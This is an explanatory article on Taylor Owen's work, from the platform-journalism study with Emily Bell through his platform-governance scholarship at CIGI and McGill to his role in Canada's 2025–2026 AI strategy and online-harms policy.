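The money was also disappointing. Facebook kept 30% of the revenue from advertising it sold on Instant Articles, and nothing from advertising the publisher sold. A survey by Digital Content Next, a trade body for online publishers, found that publishing directly on platforms brought in an average of $7.7 million per publisher, or 14% of revenue. That is a lot for products about two years old, but it doesn't account for the cost of making the content. A Snapchat channel, for example, could require a team of a dozen people. Google and Facebook, meanwhile, took 90% of the growth in digital advertising in 2015.

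Platforms influenced the journalism too. Facebook paid some publishers up to $5 million to make live video, then stopped at the end of 2016. One publisher said editors might not assign a story if the audience team expected it to do badly. Bell and Owen argued that the system worked against serious reporting because it rewarded whatever people were most likely to share. They cited the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer killed Michael Brown. News sites published far more stories about Ferguson than about the ice bucket challenge, a charity stunt, but Facebook sent far more readers to stories about the challenge. On Twitter, which did not yet rank posts by algorithm, the pattern was reversed.

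Poynter, a journalism organisation, summarised the study as finding that platforms were forces for bad journalism, but the interviews were more mixed. Publishers liked the larger audiences that platforms brought, and Billy Penn, a local news site in Philadelphia, probably could not have existed without them. Mark Thompson, chief executive of The New York Times Company, disagreed most strongly. He blamed the internet itself and thought publishers had been wrong to believe that digital advertising could ever pay for quality journalism. If he was right, publishers could leave Facebook and still be short of money.

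### Later events

Bell and Owen expected more news organisations to stop distributing and hosting their own work if the trend continued. The trend did continue for a while. *Friend and Foe*, a sequel Bell wrote with Rashidian, Brown and other colleagues but without Owen, found that platforms and publishers were converging even faster than before.

Facebook's parent company, Meta, closed Instant Articles in 2023. That August it began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers under the country's Online News Act. According to a McGill University item on Owen's work (2023), technology companies were using Canada as a trial for other places planning similar laws.

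Bell and Owen's prediction that platforms would absorb publishing held up poorly in Facebook's case, but their warning about publishers' dependence on platforms proved sound. One magazine publisher had told them that Facebook, through its control over advertising formats, "could change an entire industry overnight". In Canada, Meta later cut publishers off from their Facebook readers altogether.

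Owen's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy at McGill later described a decade of "substantial decline" in the business of journalism. The 2017 study would lead us to expect this decline, but so would Thompson's view, because publishers might have lost much of their advertising to Google and Facebook even if neither had ever carried news.

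## Platform governance and AI policy at CIGI and McGill

Owen came to McGill arguing that governments had let digital companies govern themselves and that this was harming the public. He applied this argument first to social media and later to AI. In *Disruptive Power* he had written mainly about citizens and states, but from 2018 he concentrated on the companies.

### The "ungoverned space"

Owen made the case in his 2018 interview with the McGill Reporter. It runs roughly as follows:

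For about a decade, people regarded search engines and social networks as good for democracy because these services helped activists organise and gave a voice to people excluded from public debate.

The second premise is that governments accepted this view and also hoped for economic growth, so they treated online speech differently from other speech, left taxes uncollected and labour laws unenforced, and allowed monopolies to emerge.

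The argument's third premise is that the resulting "ungoverned space" produced much innovation, but also insecure work, political radicalisation, damage to elections and huge breaches of personal data.

Conclusion: These costs now call for a serious policy response.

Owen called the harms "negative externalities", an economics term for harm to people other than those who cause it. For example, a factory may pollute a river that towns downstream then have to clean up.

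The third premise is the hardest to establish. A company that loses its customers' data has plainly caused the breach, but political polarisation has many causes, some of which predate Facebook. "Ungoverned" is also an exaggeration. In the United States, for example, Section 230 protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, a policy choice that helped the companies grow. This correction probably helps Owen's case, because it means new rules would not be the first time governments had shaped the market.

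In May 2019 Owen made the argument to the International Grand Committee on Big Data, Privacy and Democracy, a group of parliamentarians from several countries meeting in Ottawa. Owen (2019), in *Remarks by Taylor Owen*, told them that disinformation and hate speech were symptoms of how the platforms were designed. A company that earns money from attention has a reason to promote whatever holds it. Deleting a false post leaves that incentive in place, so the next one can spread just as far. He compared the platforms' situation to the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when financial incentives also worked against reform, and concluded that self-regulation would keep failing.

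The same month, he criticised the Christchurch Call, a pledge governments and technology companies made after the attacks on two mosques in New Zealand to remove terrorist content. McGill University's *Taylor Owen in The Globe and Mail* (2019) quotes him complaining that it had "no enforceable mandates" and treated a symptom of the problem.

### Free expression, state power and innovation

A law against harmful speech can easily suppress lawful speech too, as Pierre François Docquir explains in CIGI's *Models for Platform Governance* (2019), a collection that Owen edited. Germany's Network Enforcement Act made platforms apply criminal law to their users' posts, under short deadlines and the threat of very heavy fines. A platform risks a fine if it leaves up an illegal post but loses little if it deletes a legal one, so it has good reason to delete anything doubtful. Users have little or no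 means of appeal. Docquir preferred a voluntary council that would review platforms' decisions against international human rights standards.

Owen conceded much of this. He told the Grand Committee that harmful speech was one of three questions without an easy solution, along with legal liability for content and the regulation of AI. But he replied that somebody already decides what people may say online. Governments had largely left the job to companies, which look for methods they can apply cheaply worldwide, and he thought democratic institutions should lead instead. He also wanted to regulate design more than individual posts. This approach reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a regulator that tells a platform to stop promoting harmful material still has to define what is harmful.

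The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, objects to any state involvement. Its analysts argue that the public prefers private governance of speech, that anyone proposing new regulation has to overcome a presumption in favour of private governance, and that private moderators have already taken effective steps. Part of this dispute is factual. Owen thinks voluntary moderation fails because it conflicts with how the companies make money. Cato was also writing mainly about the United States, where the constitution limits speech laws more tightly than Canada's does. But in his 2019 remarks, Owen proposed little that would stop a future government from using a speech regulator against its critics.

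One objection is that rules written for giants may protect them and hinder innovation. Crews (2020), in a paper for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, argued that new platforms should be able to grow under the same Section 230 exemptions that today's giants enjoyed. Facebook can afford a large compliance department, but a start-up may not. Owen agreed that light regulation had led to innovation, but he thought the giants now kept competitors out. He proposed limiting their acquisitions and separating the ownership of platforms from the development of products that run on them. These measures would help new firms but wouldn't make content rules cheaper to follow. Owen would need to add lighter duties for small services to answer Crews fully.

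### The CIGI fellowship and essay series

Owen did much of this early work at the Centre for International Governance Innovation. He was on its board when McGill appointed him in 2018. The author note in *Models for Platform Governance* lists him as a senior fellow and as a board member "until 2019". The collection came out on 29 October 2019, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, so he became a fellow by then, most likely earlier that year as he left the board.

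The collection contains 15 essays and an introduction by Owen. In the introduction, he compared platforms to shopping malls, which are open to the public but run for their owners' profit. He then sorted 14 policies by the level at which governments should act and by how risky each would be to introduce. The table shows six of them.

| Policy | Level | Regulatory risk |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency about online advertising | International coordination | Low |
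| Digital literacy | National | Low |
| Limits on mergers and acquisitions | National | Moderate |
| Content moderation | National | High |
| Data rights | International coordination | High |
| Algorithmic accountability | International collaboration | High |

Owen argued that speech rules belong at the national level because countries have different laws and traditions. He wanted governments to coordinate on advertising so that together they would have enough market power to make global companies comply. He reserved closer collaboration for matters such as AI standards, which work only if everyone applies the same ones.

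Owen listed stronger privacy rights among the policies with wide agreement and limited risk, and blamed a lack of political will for the delay in adopting them. But he rated data rights as high risk in his own table, so some of the delay may have come from real difficulty.

Owen wanted new international institutions for this work, much as governments had built them for the post-war economy. CIGI planned to bring scholars to the Grand Committee's next meeting, in Dublin that November. In 2020, Owen and Rohinton Medhora, then CIGI's president, developed the post-war comparison in a Project Syndicate commentary calling for a "Digital Bretton Woods", a reference to the 1944 conference that created the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

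The 2019 framework had three domains: content, data and competition. Owen, the historian Heidi Tworek and the writer Nanjala Nyabola later added a fourth, infrastructure, which covers the networks, computing power, energy and labour that platforms depend on. In *Platform Governance in Canada*, Tworek and Owen (2023) applied the expanded framework to Canadian law through 16 short papers by different scholars. Tworek and Owen placed ChatGPT under infrastructure because companies build such systems partly from material that other people have put online.

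Owen also hosted *Big Tech*, a podcast that CIGI presented with The Logic, a Canadian business publication. In one season finale, he and the writer Azeem Azhar discussed Elon Musk's attempts to buy Twitter, according to CIGI's page for the podcast. Owen later hosted *Screen Time*, a 2022 series on children and technology, and *Machines Like Us*, an AI podcast that began in May 2024 and that McGill University lists under *The Globe and Mail*.

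### The McGill centre and its research

In October 2020 the Max Bell School opened the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy with Owen as director. According to Education News Canada's *New Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy launches* (2020), it would study technology governance, information ecosystems and journalism, and translate the research for the public and policymakers. Its first annual lectures featured two prominent critics of the large platforms, Shoshana Zuboff, author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, and the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow. The choice of speakers suggests that the centre took a critical view of the platforms from the start.

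Owen is also principal investigator of the Media Ecosystem Observatory, which studies how information spreads in Canada and coordinates the Canadian Digital Media Research Network. The researchers polled Canadians for the 2025 federal election. Owen (2026) reported in *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force* that one in four had encountered a fake news site, 80% were concerned about misleading content made with AI, and 80% thought there should be penalties for AI-generated disinformation. The network also documented AI-generated advertisements that imitated real news sources.

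The one-in-four figure could be too low, because people who believe a fake site is real won't report it, or too high, because others may call a genuine outlet fake if they distrust it. Seeing a fake site also doesn't mean believing it or voting differently, so the poll is better evidence that Canadians are worried than that anyone changed the election.

Platform data would help, but it is expensive. According to McGill University, Owen pointed out in April 2025 that X, formerly Twitter, charged about $40,000 a month for its most detailed access. That price effectively shut out Canadian researchers.

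Owen took a more direct part in policy as co-chair of the Canadian Commission on Democratic Expression. According to the Trudeau Foundation, his co-chair was Beverley McLachlin, a former Supreme Court justice. In June 2022 the commission published recommendations on curbing online harm. The federal government introduced an Online Harms Act in 2024 to make social media companies responsible for harmful content, but it and most of the government's other digital bills lapsed when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued. In April 2025 Owen and his colleague Helen Hayes argued that Canada's failure to regulate its digital space had become a matter of national security.

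### The AI Strategy Task Force

By then governments were losing interest in regulating AI. Owen came back from the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 describing a "vibe-shift" from managing AI's risks to competing for investment in it. In September the Canadian government announced the AI Strategy Task Force, with Owen among its members. *AI Strategy Taskforce*, a page published by the federal industry department, ISED, describes it as part of a 30-day national sprint. The law professor Teresa Scassa thought the 28-member group had little expertise in regulation, and wrote in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that one could suppose the strategy would cover everything except governance.

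In a report dated 22 January 2026, Owen and Hayes present regulation as a condition for adopting AI successfully. They cite a KPMG survey in which only 46% of Canadians said they trust AI systems, and a Telus survey in which 88% wanted stronger governance. If technical improvements can't make AI trustworthy, or the public doesn't believe they have, then people need to trust the institutions that oversee it. This is plausible, but the surveys don't show whether Canadians would trust AI more if it were regulated. Surveying them before and after a new law could help answer that.

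Owen did not ask for a general AI law, at least at first. He proposed to revive and amend two lapsed bills, the Online Harms Act and the Consumer Privacy Protection Act, and to extend the first to AI platforms. His recommendations have three aims:

- **Citizen safety.** A new Digital Safety Commission would audit algorithms, demand data from companies and impose penalties. Companies would have to assess risks before and after releasing a system, give children extra protection and remove certain material, such as child sexual abuse images.
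- **Information integrity.** Companies would label AI-generated content, add watermarks that software can detect and disclose the sources of their training data. Researchers would get secure access to data from social media and chatbots.
- **Democratic legitimacy.** People could move their data to another service or have it deleted, ask for a human to review important automated decisions, and complain to an ombudsperson. Citizens' assemblies could advise on policy.

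Suppose a 15-year-old tells a chatbot about thoughts of suicide. Under these proposals, the company would already have assessed the chatbot's effects on children and set its privacy controls high by default. The chatbot would have to follow a crisis protocol. In the California law that Owen cites, this includes referring the user to a crisis service. If the chatbot didn't follow the protocol, the family could complain to the ombudsperson, and the commission could examine the system and order changes. In the European Union, large platforms hire independent auditors to check their compliance with the Digital Services Act. Owen would give that job to the commission so that companies would not choose their own inspectors.

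Owen's centre would probably benefit from the rules on researchers' access to data. Rules that let users take their data elsewhere tend to help new platforms, and Owen was one of the advisers who came together in 2025 to build Gander, a Canadian social media app. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, but they are reasons for someone else to evaluate the results.

Social media law may also be a poor model for chatbots, because a chatbot writes its own replies in a private conversation rather than carrying posts between users. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, criticised American bills for copying age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media, where Ambrose thinks they had not worked. This criticism applies only partly to Owen. He wanted some content rules, but his crisis protocols and disclosure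 requirements are close to the targeted safeguards and transparency that Ambrose recommends.

### Children and social media bans

According to McGill University, Owen told CBC Radio a week after the date on his report that a social media ban for children under 14 would be neither feasible nor effective. This is consistent with his emphasis on design, since a ban, even if it worked, would leave the service unchanged for 14-year-olds.

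Supporters of a ban can reply that regulating design has yet to show results. Britain's Online Safety Act, one of the precedents in Owen's report, requires platforms to protect children. Nine months after those duties took effect, the regulator Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content, as the chair of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee noted in its hearing *The Online Safety Act* (2026) that November. Nine months is a short time for companies to redesign their products and for a regulator to penalise those that don't. The finding still weakens the case for relying on such duties alone, but it doesn't show that a ban would do better.

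The Logic reported in the spring of 2026 that the Canadian government still planned to bar children from social media and was considering the same for AI chatbots. The government was closer to Owen on oversight, with Marc Miller, the culture minister, stressing the need for a regulator that could hold companies accountable.

### What *AI for All* adopted

Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the national strategy, *AI for All*, on 4 June 2026. Its largest targets are economic: $200 billion in additional growth, 250,000 new jobs, and an increase in AI adoption from just over 12% to 60% by 2034. The table compares Owen's main proposals with the announcement by the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) and law firm Fasken's summary of the strategy, *Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026).

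| Owen's proposal | *AI for All* |
|---|---|
| Targeted laws before any general AI law | Targeted laws, with no general AI law announced |
| Online safety law extended to AI platforms | Online safety regime for users of social media and chatbots |
| Stronger privacy law, with rights to move and delete data | Stronger privacy protections, including against deepfakes; neither right in the announcement |
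| Labels, watermarks and disclosure of training data | Better AI transparency, without details |
| Digital Safety Commission | Not in the announcement |
| Citizens' assemblies | Not in the announcement |

The government therefore took much the same legal route as Owen but committed to few of the specific institutions he proposed. It also chose to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which will evaluate AI models. CFJC Today's *5 things you need to know about Canada’s new AI strategy* (2026), a Canadian Press story, described the strategy as light on timelines and details, so some of the missing proposals could still appear in legislation.

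It is hard to say how much of the overlap is due to Owen. The government had more than 11,000 public submissions as well as the task force's advice, and it had drafted its own online harms and privacy bills years earlier. He may have helped most by arguing, while the government was deciding whether to start again, that those bills could be adapted to AI.

Owen's main posts appear unchanged as of December 2026. He signed the January report as Beaverbrook Chair and founding director of the centre, and the Public Policy Forum still listed both positions, along with his associate professorship, in the middle of the year. His CIGI fellowship is less certain, because the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy biography that includes it may be outdated. It also lists his book with Emily Bell as forthcoming in 2021.
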